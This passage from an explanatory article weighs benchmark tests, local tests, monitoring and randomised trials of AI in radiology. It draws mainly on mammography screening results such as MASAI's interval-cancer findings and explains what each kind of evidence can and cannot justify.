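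Reader studies, like the one in the three-hospital fracture study, measure how much software changes doctors' answers. But the doctors know they are in a study, and no patient's treatment depends on what they decide. Stored images also come from patients whose care is already over, so they can't show whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Finding that out requires a trial in which some patients receive care with the software and others without it.

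### Did stored images predict the mammography trials?

Breast screening has the best evidence for comparing the two kinds of test. The first computer-aided detection programs are a discouraging precedent. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that, in a large analysis of community practices, these programs did not improve screening accuracy and made some measures worse.

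For newer systems, Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.89, but the prediction interval for a new screening programme ran from 0.73 to 0.96. Enriched test sets did not produce higher AUCs than consecutive patients, and newer studies did not report higher AUCs than older ones. The review also compiled studies of how many cancers screening found with and without AI:

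| Study | How AI was used | Design | Cancers found, relative to usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Chose between one and two readers, and marked suspicious areas | Randomised, 105,915 women | 1.29 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two radiologists | Same women, both methods | 1.04 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supported a single radiologist | Prospective cohort | 1.14 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose whether to use it | 463,094 women, not randomised | 1.18 |

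Tests on stored images therefore correctly indicated that these systems could find at least as many cancers as usual reading, but they could not have shown how many more, because that depended on how each programme used the software. PRAIM is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because radiologists who chose to use AI may differ from those who didn't.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women benefit, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening and the next one, are a better measure. When researchers tested AI programs on the earlier, apparently normal mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer, the programs flagged 41% of the mammograms in a UK study and 45% in a Norwegian one.

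Clinics could prevent far fewer interval cancers than the Norwegian figure suggests. That figure assumes that the program flags 10% of all women, whereas MASAI's radiologists recalled about 2% in an interim analysis, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Flags can also be in the wrong place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), a program gave raised risk scores to 27 of 46 screening examinations of women with interval cancers but marked the true site of the cancer in only 16. A Swedish study of 429 interval cancers, which counted only correctly located flags, predicted 19% fewer interval cancers if the program flagged 10% of women and 11% fewer if it flagged 4%.

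*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final MASAI results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. That is very close to the more cautious Swedish prediction, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore rules out a 41% reduction, but can't distinguish 19% from 11% or from no reduction. The AusDoc headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the result. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did.

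Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 extra cancers per 1,000 might have appeared at the next screening or later, or might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds would help separate these possibilities. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive. Nobody yet knows the effect on deaths.

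MASAI tested one system in one country, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. England's National Health Service has begun recruiting for a larger trial called EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial will cost £10 million and run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

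### What each kind of evidence can justify

| Evidence | What a good result justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sequestered benchmark | Putting a product on a shortlist, or preferring it to a rival tested on the same images | Accuracy with machines or patients missing from the benchmark |
| Local test, including a silent run | Starting supervised use at that hospital, with a threshold set for its patients | Small losses of accuracy, rare diseases, and results elsewhere |
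| Monitoring | Continuing to use the product | Missed disease, until later records reveal it |
| Randomised trial | Claiming that a particular way of using the product improves the outcomes measured | Other products, later versions, and clinics that work differently |

A bad test result often supports a firmer conclusion than a good one. A product that misses half of the critical findings in a local test is unsuitable for that hospital, whatever its benchmark score. But a product that detects all 20 critical findings in a test could still have a true sensitivity of 83%.

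Hospitals usually have to decide without a trial, since only three of the 1,357 devices in Lunde's search had a study of patient outcomes. How much that matters depends on what happens when the software is wrong. If it only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, an error delays a diagnosis, and a benchmark, a local test and monitoring of delays may be enough. If it clears patients whose images no doctor will read, an error can leave disease undetected until symptoms appear, so a hospital should wait for a trial of that use.
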